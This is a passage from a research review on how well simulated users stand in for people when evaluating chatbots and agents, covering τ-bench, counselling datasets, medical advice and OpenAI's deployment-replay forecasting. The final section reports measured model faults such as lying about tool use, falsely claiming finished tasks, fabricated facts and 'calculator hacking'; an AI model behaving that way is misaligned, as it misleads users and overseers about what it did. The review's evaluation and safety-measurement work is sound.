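Real agents spent about 40% of their turns doing something other than offering a solution. In the generated calls, about 30% of the agent's turns offered a solution and about 45% explained a process. The generated calls go roughly how a contact-centre manager might want calls to go, so they are a poor source of difficult cases.

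Generated calls matched recorded ones in the amount of technical language in most languages. One method, in which separate models took turns as agent and customer, also reproduced the amount of repetition. Devanathan and colleagues also report that the customer's emotional arc was easier to reproduce than the agent's, but the evidence for this is weak. With the simplest method in English, customer arcs had a divergence of 0.206 that was not statistically significant, while question types had a divergence of only 0.008 that was. Question types come from every turn, but each of the 50 English calls has only one customer arc, so the test had little chance of detecting a mismatch in the arcs.

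### Counselling

How a client feels at the end of a counselling conversation should depend on what the counsellor said during it. A generated conversation can therefore reach a realistic ending through unrealistic exchanges. Gong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Right Destination, Wrong Journey*, looked for this problem in ten collections of dialogues. Their reference was ESConv, a set of 1,300 text chats between people seeking help and trained peer supporters. Language models wrote seven of the other collections, one consists of demonstrations acted by professionals, and one combines real counsellors' turns with generated clients. GPT-5.6 Luna labelled the emotion in each client message, and the team converted these labels into distress scores.

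In ESConv, 67.3% of the chats ended with the client in a positive mood. Some generated collections came close to that share, but they ranged from 7.2% to 88.2%. Even in those that came close, clients' moods changed differently over the course of the chat. Clients in ESConv first showed clear signs of recovery a little over halfway through, on average, and often wavered. In two sets where separate models played client and counsellor, 57% and 44% of the clients never changed mood, against 0.8% in ESConv. The prompts for another collection asked for emotional ups and downs, and its clients changed mood too often, between neighbouring messages 51% of the time, compared with 39% in ESConv.

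In three of the generated collections, suggestions also made up almost half of the counsellor's turns, compared with 14.5% in ESConv. Real supporters talked about their own experiences in 12% of their turns, while generated ones hardly ever did.

Gong and colleagues also measured how far clients respond to counsellors. They calculated, in bits, how much the counsellor's latest turn helps predict whether the client's next message will show low, medium or high distress, given the client's current level. To remove coincidences, they subtracted the score obtained after shuffling the counsellor's turns within the same fifth of the conversation. Two model-written speakers may follow the same schedule, and if advice and relief both tend to arrive near the end, the advice will seem to have helped even when neither speaker was reacting to the other.

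After this correction, the counsellor's choice of strategy carried 0.039 bits of information about the client's next state in ESConv, and the counsellor's emotion carried 0.019 bits. All the generated sets scored significantly lower on emotion, and most did on strategy. But the ESConv figures are also tiny, since perfectly predicting three equally likely levels would take 1.58 bits. Even a real supporter's turn, when labelled this coarsely, is therefore of very little use for predicting how the client will feel next.

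The team then tried to fix each problem by asking for the missing behaviour in the prompt. For each behaviour, GPT-4o wrote 100 conversations with the original prompt and 100 with a revised one. Recovery began 38% of the way through the conversation instead of 26%, which closed 40% of the gap with ESConv. The strategy score rose from 0.007 to 0.013 bits, closing about 19% of the gap, and the emotion score barely changed. A model can plan a late recovery before it writes the first line, which it can't do for a reaction to something the counsellor hasn't said yet.

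The study's main weakness is that ESConv is its only fully real reference. The acted demonstrations, in which people spoke every word, also differed significantly from ESConv in how distress developed, and only 27.7% of them ended positively. Some of the difference between ESConv and the generated collections may therefore reflect different kinds of counselling. A second large collection of real sessions would help to separate this effect from the effect of generating the conversations.

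*Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026) sorts therapists' turns into ten moves, such as asking a question, offering an interpretation or teaching a skill. Five licensed psychologists tested the scheme on real and generated sessions. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GLM 5.2 and GPT 5.6 Terra then acted as therapist, both writing the next turn after each prefix of a recorded session and leading whole sessions with a language model as the client.

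With recorded prefixes, all three models asked questions much more often than the human therapists did. The frequency of most other moves changed over the session much as it did for the humans. The models taught skills at about the human rate, but only because they continued exercises that the human therapist had started. They almost never started an exercise in the generated sessions. GPT 5.6 Terra changed the most between settings. Its rate of questions nearly halved, and its rate of reflecting or validating what the client had said tripled.

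The same model can therefore seem to behave differently as a therapist in recorded and generated sessions, so the choice of test matters. This doesn't show that unrealistic clients caused the change, because moving to generated sessions removed the human therapist's earlier turns, which had been guiding the model, as well as replacing the client. The real sessions were also spoken, while the models worked in text.

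### Do newer models narrow the gap?

Many of the figures above come from old models. Ivey and colleagues used open models from 2024 or earlier, and Mayor and colleagues used GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A current model may not write telephone turns six times too long, and one that does might stop if told to be brief.

Stronger models seem to improve on some features. When Devanathan and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1-mini with GPT-4o, six of their measures improved, including sentence complexity and readability, and none got worse. Disfluency, question types and the agent's proactivity still didn't match the recorded conversations, whichever model they used.

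The best evidence on recent models comes from Gong and colleagues, who repeated their prompt experiments with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. None closed even 15% of the gap on either measure of responsiveness, or on how much a client's distress fell after each counsellor turn. This suggests that getting a model to react like a person is harder than getting it to write like one, at least in counselling and with prompting alone.

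Training a model to simulate users may work better than prompting one. Lee and colleagues trained a model on one of a person's two conversations and tested it on the other. It matched whether the person's next message was reflective 77% of the time, up from 62%, but was no better at predicting what the message said. In MirrorBench, a small Llama model trained to simulate users resembled real people more closely than several much larger general-purpose models did.

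### Does unrealistic style change a score?

These differences matter to a benchmark only if they change its results. A refund agent needs Mei's order number and her choice of return or exchange, and a capable model can probably find these as easily in a formal message as in a clumsy one. Even if generated customers are easier to deal with, they may be equally so for every agent, which would leave the agents' ranking unchanged.

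This argument works well for spelling and politeness, but it is weaker for behaviour that changes what the agent learns or how many chances it gets. Suppose agent A understands every request at once, agent B needs three attempts, and half of all real shoppers leave after the first failure. Both agents resolve every request from simulated shoppers who never leave, but with real shoppers A still resolves them all and B resolves half. Counselling tests have a similar problem if the simulated client cheers up whatever the counsellor says, because a bad counsellor will then appear to help about as much as a good one.

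Devanathan and colleagues provide some evidence that the differences have practical effects. They tuned prompts for a program that reads a call and answers questions such as whether the agent verified the customer's name. They tuned some prompts on real transcripts and others on generated versions, with the same questions and answers. On a test of 4,184 questions, the prompts tuned on real transcripts had an average F1 score of 0.664, where F1 measures accuracy from 0 to 1. Prompts tuned on the best generated transcripts scored 0.598, and the gap was larger in languages other than English.

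Unrealistic style may be only part of the explanation. In a separate check of how well transcripts agreed with their quality-control forms, the same generation method scored 0.86 in English and 0.75 in Spanish, so some generated transcripts were probably paired with wrong answers. This would harm the tuning however natural the calls sounded. The experiment measures how useful the transcripts are for writing prompts, and a set that is poor for this purpose might still rank finished models correctly.

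A direct test would start with recorded conversations and have a model rewrite the human turns in its usual style, keeping every fact in the same place. The tester would run several agents on both versions and compare their success rates and ranking. If neither changed, the style would be harmless for that task. A second experiment would keep the original wording but change when simulated shoppers reveal information and when they give up. Swapping one simulated shopper for another, as Seshadri and colleagues did, changes the wording and the behavior at once, so it can't show which difference changed the score.

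## Do scores with simulated users match scores with people?

To check whether unrealistic simulated users distort a score, a tester can replace them with people while keeping the agent and tasks the same. Researchers have made this comparison for customer service, medical advice, mathematics tutoring and document writing. All the people in these studies were paid participants, and those in the customer-service and medical studies acted out assigned situations instead of seeking help with their own problems.

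### Replacing the user in τ-bench

Mei's return is one of τ-bench's 115 retail tasks, and the benchmark also has 50 airline tasks. In each task, the agent can't see the user's instructions, and a program checks the final database and the agent's messages. Replacing the simulated user with a person changes nothing else, so a consistent change in the success rate must come from the user. Zhou and colleagues did this for all 165 tasks, with GPT-5.2 as the agent. They recruited 451 Americans through Prolific, in three separate groups. Each group covered every task, for a total of 495 conversations. Each participant read the instructions beside a chat window and played the customer. The team also had 31 language models play the user on the same tasks.

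GPT-5.2 passed 63.6% of the tasks with people and up to 77.8% with simulated users. Chance could shift the human figure by about four points either way, which is far too little to explain a gap of 14, although 77.8% is the most extreme of 31 results. Most of the general-purpose models that simulated users gave GPT-5.2 a higher success rate than people did. Four models that developers had trained to imitate users or human conversation all gave it a lower one. Zhou and colleagues attribute the lower rates to these models' difficulty in following the instructions. One of the four, UserLM-8B, sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent.

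One of their examples shows how a simulated user can make a task easier. A participant returning an air purifier typed only a name and a postcode, then tried a username when the lookup failed, and later couldn't identify the order. The return took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the name and postcode in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and completed the return in three turns.

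The human conversations may be unusually tidy, because Zhou and colleagues had GPT-5 grade how well each participant played the customer and kept only the conversations that passed. In a check on 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that one of the researchers considered acceptable. If the rejected participants were more confused or careless than the rest, the agent's success rate with an unfiltered group would have been lower than 63.6%.

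Participants also often disagreed with the database check. They judged the agent successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed it, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. Neither measure is clearly right, because customers can't see whether a refund went to the correct card, and the check fails reasonable solutions that differ from the expected one. When GPT-5.1 filled in the survey, its answers were slightly stricter than people's about whether the agent had completed the task, but much more generous about the service. On a three-option question about whether the agent felt human-like, its average answer was more than a full option higher.

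### The User-Sim Index

Zhou and colleagues take the unweighted average of six comparisons to get a score from 0 to 100, the User-Sim Index. Four compare behaviour: communication style, how much information the user gives and how early, how the user handles uncertainty and questions, and how often the user complains or changes approach. The fifth compares survey answers. The sixth measures how closely success rates match, calculated as 100 × (1 − calibration error).

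The Dice coefficient for each behaviour is twice the smaller value divided by the sum of the two values, times 100, so identical values would give 100. GPT-4o used a politeness marker such as "please" or "sorry" in 49.0% of its turns, while people did so in 15.3%. The coefficient is therefore 2 × 15.3 / (49.0 + 15.3) × 100 = 47.6.

| Part of the index | One group of people compared with another | DeepSeek-V3.1 | GPT-5.1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
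|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 | 47.3 | 26.4 |
| Information given | 97.9 | 86.6 | 77.4 | 71.2 |
| Uncertainty and questions | 88.0 | 74.5 | 73.3 | 50.8 |
| Complaints and changes of approach | 93.5 | 87.6 | 88.1 | 48.9 |
| Survey answers | 97.4 | 74.3 | 72.1 | 72.7 |
| Match in success rates | 91.9 | 88.1 | 82.8 | 91.9 |
| User-Sim Index | 92.7 | 76.0 | 73.5 | 60.3 |

DeepSeek-V3.1 scored highest of the simulators, at 76.0. However, the Dice coefficient depends only on the ratio between two rates, so a rare habit counts as much as a common one. If people ask for clarification in 0.8% of turns and a simulator never does, the simulator scores 0 for that behaviour, even though the difference would hardly be noticeable in a conversation. The coefficient also compares averages, so simulated users who all write messages of about the same length can score 100 for length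 against people whose message lengths vary much more.

A high index score doesn't guarantee accurate success rates. GPT-5.1 came fourth of the 31 simulators on the index but had the sixth-largest calibration error, at 0.172. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came 28th but had the lowest calibration error, 0.081, which equalled the error between one group of people and another. Even a perfect simulator would score above zero, because the calibration error adds up absolute gaps and chance differences between groups therefore don't cancel out. The median simulator's error was 0.123, about four points worse than a second group of people, so the problem is much smaller than it appears from the 14-point difference in the headline figures.

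Making a simulator act more like a person can make the success rates measured with it less accurate. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, push back and show frustration after errors. On 50 tasks, its politeness became closer to people's, but its calibration error rose from 0.18 to 0.29. *CUEing User Simulators* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. The success rate with people was 61%, and a plain Llama simulator came closer to that than Llama did with any of the methods designed to make it behave like particular users. The paper recommends checking outcomes directly instead of assuming that a natural-sounding simulator will get them right.

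Newer general-purpose models aren't necessarily better either. According to *MIMESIS* (2026), GPT-5.5 had a calibration error of 0.188 on τ-bench, which would put it among the worst of the 31. MIMESIS-9B, a much smaller model that the paper's team trained to simulate users, had an error of 0.069.

### Measuring the gap by difficulty

Seshadri and colleagues adapted the calibration error from a measure of whether a classifier's confidence matches its accuracy. They divide the tasks into groups and calculate:

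calibration error = w₁ × |h₁ − s₁| + w₂ × |h₂ − s₂| + …

Here h₁ is the agent's success rate with people in the first group of tasks, s₁ is its success rate with simulated users, and w₁ is that group's share of the human conversations. The weights matter when the groups differ in size. For example, three quarters of a shop's conversations might be about simple refunds, where the two success rates differ by 8 points, and one quarter about awkward refunds, where they differ by 20. The calibration error would then be 0.75 × 8 + 0.25 × 20 = 11 points.

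The team used 18 of τ-bench's retail tasks, with GPT-4o as both the agent and the simulated user. They had GPT-4o attempt every retail task five times, then chose three tasks at each number of successes, from zero to five. Participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria each acted out four of these tasks. The instructions contained no names or personality descriptions, so that participants would write as they normally would.

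GPT-4o succeeded 45.2% of the time with American participants and averaged 50.0% with simulated users on the same tasks, a gap of about five points. The calibration error was larger, at 15.1 points, because the simulated scores were too low on some tasks and too high on others. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on tasks where it had never succeeded with simulated users, and only 39.0% of the time on tasks where it had succeeded in three of five simulated runs.

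### Why the hardest tasks looked easier with people

Simulated users' mistakes may explain some of the 30.8% figure. A simulated user can misread the same instruction in every run, which makes the task look impossible, whereas some people will read it correctly. But part of the figure is probably an artifact of how the team grouped the tasks.

Suppose an agent's true success rate on a task is 10% with both people and simulated users. The chance that it fails five simulated runs in a row is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so most tasks like this will end up in the 0% group. When people attempt these tasks, the agent will succeed 10% of the time, and the simulation will seem to have underestimated its success rate by ten points. The simulated users were accurate, but five runs were too few to show it. This is an example of regression to the mean, the tendency of extreme results to be followed by less extreme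 ones. The same effect can make the simulation seem to overestimate success on tasks in the 100% group.

The size of this effect depends on how common each true success rate is. If every rate from 0% to 100% were equally common, tasks with no successes in five runs would have an average true rate of about 14%, and tasks with three successes would average about 57%.

| Successes in five simulated runs | Rate the study assigns | Expected rate if people and simulated users were equivalent | Observed rate with Americans |
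|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 14% | 30.8% |
| 3 | 60% | 57% | 39.0% |

Regression to the mean could thus explain almost half of the underestimate on the hardest tasks, or less if many of those tasks really were nearly impossible. It explains hardly any of the overestimate in the 60% group. But each group contains only three tasks, so one unusual task could produce a large gap in either.

Under the same assumption, the calibration error would average almost nine points across the six groups even if people and simulated users had identical true success rates. The reported error of 15.1 points therefore overstates how much the simulated users' success rates differ from people's.

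The groups also seem unstable. When Seshadri and colleagues repeated the five runs after telling the simulated user to be less polite, 11 of the 18 tasks changed groups. They take this as a sign that task difficulty is sensitive to the prompt. But if true success rates were spread evenly, repeating the runs with the original prompt would also move about 11 tasks on average. A better design would choose the tasks with one set of simulated runs and measure the success rate with a fresh set. This problem should affect Zhou and colleagues' difficulty groups much less because they use the average success rate over all 31 simulators.

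### Dialect and country

Seshadri and colleagues also compared groups of participants, using the same tasks and simulated results. In the United States, they recruited White participants who said they mostly spoke Standard American English and Black participants who said they mostly spoke African American Vernacular English (AAVE).

| Participants | Agent's success rate | Calibration error, in points |
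|---|---|---|
| Standard American English, all ages | 50.6% | 11.7 |
| AAVE, all ages | 39.4% | 20.3 |
| Standard American English, 18–34 | 49.2% | 13.0 |
| AAVE, 18–34 | 41.0% | 18.9 |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 |
| AAVE, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 |
| India, 18–34 | 46.2% | 18.9 |
| Kenya, 18–34 | 43.5% | 15.6 |
| Nigeria, 18–34 | 43.7% | 17.6 |

The simulated average of 50.0% is within a point of the result for speakers of Standard American English, but more than ten points too high for AAVE speakers. A shop that relied on that average would expect both groups to get equally good service. The gap between the two groups remained statistically significant after the team adjusted for age, education, experience with AI and task difficulty. Regression to the mean can't explain the gap, since both groups faced the same tasks. The differences between countries weren't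 significant, and only 22 of the AAVE speakers were 55 or older.

It is less clear that dialect itself caused the difference. The two groups also differed in race. Their messages were, on average, almost equally long and polite. The agent chose the right action but got details wrong, such as the item or payment method, in 39.0% of conversations with AAVE speakers, compared with 25.2% for speakers of Standard American English. A study that kept the requests fixed and changed only the dialect would show whether the wording was responsible.

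Specifying the simulated user's origin in its prompt had mixed effects. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced its calibration error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. A similar change raised the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points and hardly changed it for Nigerians. Even the Indian result is doubtful, because the simulated success rate rose to 55.6%, further from the 46.2% that the agent achieved with people in India. The team also regrouped the tasks after changing the prompt, so some of these changes may be noise.

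### How acting affects the human scores

The success rates with human users in both τ-bench studies partly measure how well people follow written instructions. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated users, and judged who was responsible for each failure. They blamed the user alone for 62.2% of the failures with people and 40.0% of those with simulated users.

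Some of these failures wouldn't count as failures in a real shop. Suppose a participant playing Mei forgets to ask how much money each option would save. The agent never states the two figures, so it fails the task. A real customer who didn't ask probably didn't want to know. A participant can also misread the instructions and return the wrong item, whereas a real customer knows which item is broken.

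However, real customers cause problems that participants don't, such as arguing at length about a policy because their own money is at stake. An agent's success rate could therefore be higher or lower with real customers than with participants. The studies give good evidence that simulated users and people acting out the same instructions produce different scores, but neither score is a direct estimate of how the agent would do with real customers.

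### Medical advice

Bean and colleagues tested a task scored on the user's decision rather than the agent's action. Their 1,298 participants in the United Kingdom acted out medical situations written by doctors. Each participant read a description of a patient, chose one of five courses of action, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions that influenced the choice. The team randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever source they would normally use at home. Most of the last group used a search engine or went straight to a trusted website.

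When the team gave the models the full descriptions directly, without a user, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Participants using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the group without an assigned model, who used their normal sources. The models alone chose the right course of action 56.3% of the time, while participants using them did so less than 44.2% of the time, about the same as the group without an assigned model.

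The models mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% to 73.2% of conversations, well below their score when given the full description. Participants often hadn't told them enough. Many participants then left the relevant condition out of their final answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions per conversation, and only a third of all suggestions were correct, so participants had to decide which to believe.

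The team repeated the experiment with GPT-4o as the patient, giving it the same description, a model to consult, and an instruction to behave as someone without medical knowledge. These simulated patients named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases and chose the right course of action in 57.3%. The 60.7% is closer to the human result than the models' 94.9% is, but it still greatly overstates how helpful the models were. GPT-4o knows a lot of medicine, and telling it to act as if it doesn't may not make it as easily misled as a real person.

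Simulated scores were also poor predictors of which situations people would find difficult. When a situation's simulated score for choosing the course of action was ten points higher, its human score was only two to three points higher, depending on the model, and these estimates were very uncertain. For naming conditions, simulated and human scores showed no relation. The simulated patients' answers also varied much less than people's. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and situation, the simulated patients chose the right course of action in either all ten attempts or none.

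This is strong evidence against using that simulator to decide whether a medical chatbot is safe for the public, but weaker evidence about current systems. The three chatbots date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing symptoms. The participants weren't ill, so they had less reason to be careful than patients do. Another simulator might also do better than GPT-4o with a short prompt.

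### The evidence for simulation

The best results for simulated users come from SimulatorArena, for which Dou and colleagues had 107 crowd workers talk to nine assistants. The workers had more freedom than participants in the other studies. They chose a mathematics problem or a document topic that interested them, and could write about a topic of their own. They then rated the assistant from 1 to 10.

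For each human conversation, the team created a simulated user with a profile of the person involved, covering habits such as message length and how they gave feedback. A language model rated the simulated conversations. The correlations of 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for document writing are between these ratings and human ratings, calculated across 27 groups of conversations. Each group contains one assistant's conversations at one difficulty level or with one type of document.

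Some of the remaining disagreement comes from the LLM judge. Its ratings of the original human conversations had correlations of 0.83 and 0.89 with the participants' ratings. Replacing the human conversations with simulated ones therefore lowered the correlation by only 0.06 in tutoring, but by 0.19 in document writing. A simulated conversation cost about ten cents, compared with more than five dollars for one with a person.

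The profiles may give the simulator an unfair advantage, because the team extracted them from the same conversations whose ratings it wanted to predict. If someone became frustrated with a bad tutor, the profile could describe a user who expresses frustration, and the simulated conversation would be more likely to get a low rating. A developer testing a new assistant has no such record of how people react to it. Without profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) reports that trained simulators predict SimulatorArena's human ratings better than prompted ones do, but these simulators rated existing human conversations instead of holding new ones.

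### Do rankings survive?

Even if simulated users give the wrong success rates, they may still rank agents in the right order. The τ-bench studies can't show whether they do, because people talked to only one agent in each study. Zhou and colleagues repeated part of their simulation with Gemini 3.1 Pro as the agent and found that the simulators kept roughly the same order on the User-Sim Index. But that index ranks simulators, and nobody compared how often Gemini and GPT-5.2 succeeded when talking to people.

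Dou and colleagues compared simulated and human ratings of nine assistants. In tutoring, the rank correlation between the two was 0.85 to 0.97, depending on the simulator. In document writing it was 0.17 to 0.47, probably because seven of the assistants received similar average ratings from people, between 8.45 and 8.82, so their order may be mostly chance. The other two, both versions of Phi-3, did clearly worse. For one simulator, the rank correlation in document writing was 0.37, but a correlation that takes the size of the differences into account was 0.93. The simulated ratings could identify the two Phi-3 models as worse but couldn't reliably rank the other seven.

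Dou and colleagues later used their best tutoring simulator to compare 18 assistants on a fixed set of 50 problems. Six of those assistants had also taught people in the original study:

| Tutor | Rating from people | Rating with simulated users | People reaching the correct answer | Simulated users reaching the correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 8.20 | 8.66 | 66% | 76% |
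| GPT-4 Turbo | 7.98 | 8.60 | 65% | 84% |
| GPT-4o mini | 7.56 | 8.56 | 64% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.20 | 8.08 | 70% | 64% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.70 | 6.48 | 50% | 46% |
| Phi-3 medium | 5.67 | 6.35 | 79% | 51% |

Ratings from simulated users put the six tutors in the same order as ratings from people, even though most of the simulated ratings are too high. The shares of correct answers give a different order, with Phi-3 medium the best of the six with people and second worst with simulated users. The comparison isn't perfectly controlled, since people chose their own problems, and with about 50 conversations per tutor each percentage could be off by about 14 points. The result for Phi-3 medium with people is especially doubtful because it excludes conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution immediately, which left only 33. Even so, simulated users may reproduce people's ranking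 on one measure but not on another, so a tester should check the measure that will decide which model to use.

Using people to check the ranking of two similar agents is expensive. Zhou and colleagues suggest comparing agents broadly with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to see whether the ranking stays the same. This can confirm that one agent is much better than another. But if two agents succeed with 60% and 65% of people, a tester needs about 1,500 human conversations with each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. At SimulatorArena's prices, that would cost roughly $9,000 per agent.

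## Replaying real conversations to forecast a new model's behaviour

A company that already runs a chatbot has logs of people using it for their own needs. It can replay these conversations with a new model instead of hiring people to play users. OpenAI now does this before releasing new models and calls it Deployment Simulation. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares the method's forecasts with how models behaved after release. This tests predictive validity with real users, which the studies with paid participants couldn't do. But the forecasts cover only faults, such as inventing facts or helping with a crime, and a model with few faults may still fail to give users what they wanted.

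### From old conversations to a forecast

The method has five steps:

1. Choose user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model. Keep each conversation up to the chosen message and discard the rest.
2. Have the new model write the next reply to each of these prefixes, in conditions as close as possible to real use.
3. Search the replies automatically for kinds of fault that nobody was tracking.
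4. Have an LLM judge with fixed instructions label each reply for every known fault. The share of replies with a given fault is the forecast for that fault.
5. After release, run the same judge on real conversations with the new model and compare the rates.

If Y is the current model and X is the new one, r(X→Y) is the share of X's replies that have a given fault when X answers prefixes from conversations with Y. It is used to forecast r(X), the share of X's replies that have the fault in real use. For example, if GPT-5.4 answers 200,000 prefixes from GPT-5.2's conversations and the judge finds hateful content in 50 of the replies, r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2) is 25 per 100,000, and OpenAI would expect about the same rate after release.

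Williams and colleagues used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after automatically removing identifying details. The conversations were with the "Thinking" versions of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, which reason in writing before they answer. The team left out business accounts, temporary chats, conversations with attached files, and users who hadn't allowed OpenAI to use their data to improve its models. They used GPT-5 Thinking as the judge to check for 20 faults. Eleven were kinds of harmful content, such as harassment or unsafe advice about self-harm. Most of the others were kinds of dishonesty, such as falsely claiming to have finished a task.

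Using the same judge before and after release makes the comparison fair, but it can also hide the judge's mistakes. If the judge misses half of all invented facts in both sets of replies, the forecast can exactly match the rate measured after release, even though both are half the true rate.

### How accurate the forecasts were

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports forecasts for 20 faults in each of three releases, which gives 60 pairs of predicted and observed rates. The correlation between predicted and observed rates was 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a doubling counts the same for rare and common faults. The median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. For a fault that occurs 10 times per 100,000 replies, that means a forecast of 15 or 6.7.

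The correlation between forecasts and outcomes is high partly because some faults are much more common than others. Rates ranged from about two per 100,000 replies to more than 300, so a forecast of no change from an earlier model could also correlate highly with the outcomes. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the forecasts and 0.87 for GPT-5.2's rates repeated unchanged.

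The table shows six of the 20 faults, with rates per 100,000 replies. The last two columns give the factor by which each prediction was off.

| Fault | GPT-5.2 in use | Forecast for GPT-5.4 | GPT-5.4 in use | Error of the forecast | Error of assuming no change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 | 1.04 | 3.2 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
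| Hateful content | 17.9 | 25.1 | 39.0 | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 | 2.5 | 1.2 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 | 20.7 | 3.2 |

In calculator hacking, the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while behaving as if it had searched for something. The replay suggested that the rate of calculator hacking would fall to less than a sixth of its old level, but it more than tripled. Williams and colleagues calculate multiplicative error by dividing the larger of the forecast and actual rates by the smaller, so overestimates and underestimates count equally. The error for calculator hacking was 35.2 / 1.7 = 20.7, the largest in the GPT-5.4 forecasts.

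A multiplicative error gives rare faults as much weight as common ones. The forecast for calculator hacking missed about 34 cases per 100,000 replies, while the forecast for fabricated facts missed about 195, even though its multiplicative error was much smaller, at 2.5. A developer deciding whether to release a model might care more about the missed cases of fabricated facts.

### Comparison with simpler forecasts

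Williams and colleagues compared replay with two simpler forecasting methods. One assumes that each fault will be as common as it was in the previous model. The other covers nine kinds of harmful content and uses "Challenging Prompts", a set of difficult conversations that OpenAI already runs on new models.

Over three releases, these nine categories give 27 changes to predict. In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these large changes, and the Challenging Prompts predicted 7. Across all 27 changes, replay predicted 20 correctly and the Challenging Prompts predicted 16.

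Three of the Challenging Prompts' six misses were for extremist content. Every model had a failure rate of 0% on those prompts, so the predicted change was zero, which counted as a miss each time. With extremist content excluded, replay was right about nine of the ten remaining shifts and the Challenging Prompts about seven. Replay's three correct predictions for extremism also rested on very little evidence, since a forecast of 1.3 per 100,000 in a sample of around 200,000 replies amounts to two or three replies. Only four of the 13 large shifts came with GPT-5.4. The team calculated the "forecasts" for the other nine after the models' release.

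Replay did no better overall than assuming that fault rates would stay the same. The team's preregistered test scored each forecast by how surprising it made the observed number of faults. Replay did better for 11 of the 20 faults, but its average score was slightly worse (p = 0.66). Calculator hacking accounts for most of the deficit, but replay would still be very slightly behind without it. Replay's almost exact prediction of the sharp rise in lying about tools roughly offsets its poor forecast for fabricated facts.

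Williams and colleagues point out that replay did better on large changes. It was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but for only three of the other nine. It is reasonable to care most about large changes, but selecting them afterwards puts the old rates at a disadvantage, because they are off by at least that factor for every fault in the group. A developer doesn't know before release which faults will change, and so has to decide whether to trust a forecast of a large increase.

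The history of the forecasts is also a reason for some caution. The team registered its first set on 6 March 2026, before GPT-5.4's release. It then improved its software and registered a second set on 20 April, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. After looking, the team found two errors in the figures for the simpler methods, and correcting them reduced replay's advantage. In the final analysis, replay beat the Challenging Prompts for six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but Williams and colleagues say this shouldn't count as confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. The forecasts registered before the release weren't significantly better than those from either simpler method.

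Replay can also find faults that nobody thought to test for. Calculator hacking first appeared with GPT-5.1, and the team's automatic search would have found it in replayed conversations before that release. However, this is only one fairly common fault, and the team ran the search with hindsight. A search of about 700,000 real GPT-5.4 conversations found no new kind of misaligned behaviour, so that release gave no chance to test whether replay would have caught one.

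### Environment error and prefix error

A forecast can fail because the replay doesn't reproduce the conditions of real use, which Williams and colleagues call environment error. For example, if a shop's test system can't look up orders, an agent may make up a delivery date instead of finding the actual one, as it would in the real system. A forecast can also fail because people start having different conversations with the new model, which Williams and colleagues call prefix error. This can happen if customers bring harder problems to a better agent, as in Li's example of the email-writing models.

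To separate them, the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own conversations after release:

- Environment error compares r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.4) with r(GPT-5.4). The model and the mix of conversations are the same, so any difference beyond chance comes from the replay's conditions.
- Prefix error compares r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.2) with r(GPT-5.4→GPT-5.4). The model and conditions are the same, and only the source of the prefixes differs.

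The two errors multiply, so if the replay's conditions halve a fault's rate and the old prefixes halve it again, the forecast will be a quarter of the real rate. The errors can also partly cancel if one raises the rate and the other lowers it.

The largest errors came mainly from the environment. With a perfect environment, the worst forecast for GPT-5.4 would have been off by a factor of about 2.5, so prefix error can explain at most that much of the 20.7-fold error for calculator hacking. That leaves a factor of at least eight for the environment. Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that their replay software generated replies differently from ChatGPT, and say they have since fixed this. Tools are harder to reproduce because a web search today won't return what it did in January. OpenAI has experimented with language models that imitate the tools' responses.

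If the diagnosis is right, it is encouraging for replay, because engineers can improve the environment but can't know in advance what people will ask a new model. A developer can also measure environment error before release by replaying the current model on its own conversations and comparing r(Y→Y) with r(Y). Measuring prefix error requires conversations with the new model, so the developer can do it only after release.

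OpenAI's later reports show progress but leave one model's forecasts untested. In April 2026, the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) described the method as experimental and its estimates as sometimes significantly biased. By July, the median environment error was 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour such as dishonesty, according to the *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). But OpenAI had changed its software so much in the meantime that it couldn't fairly compare the GPT-5.5 forecasts with what happened after release. The fifth step, which tests the forecast, therefore failed for that model.

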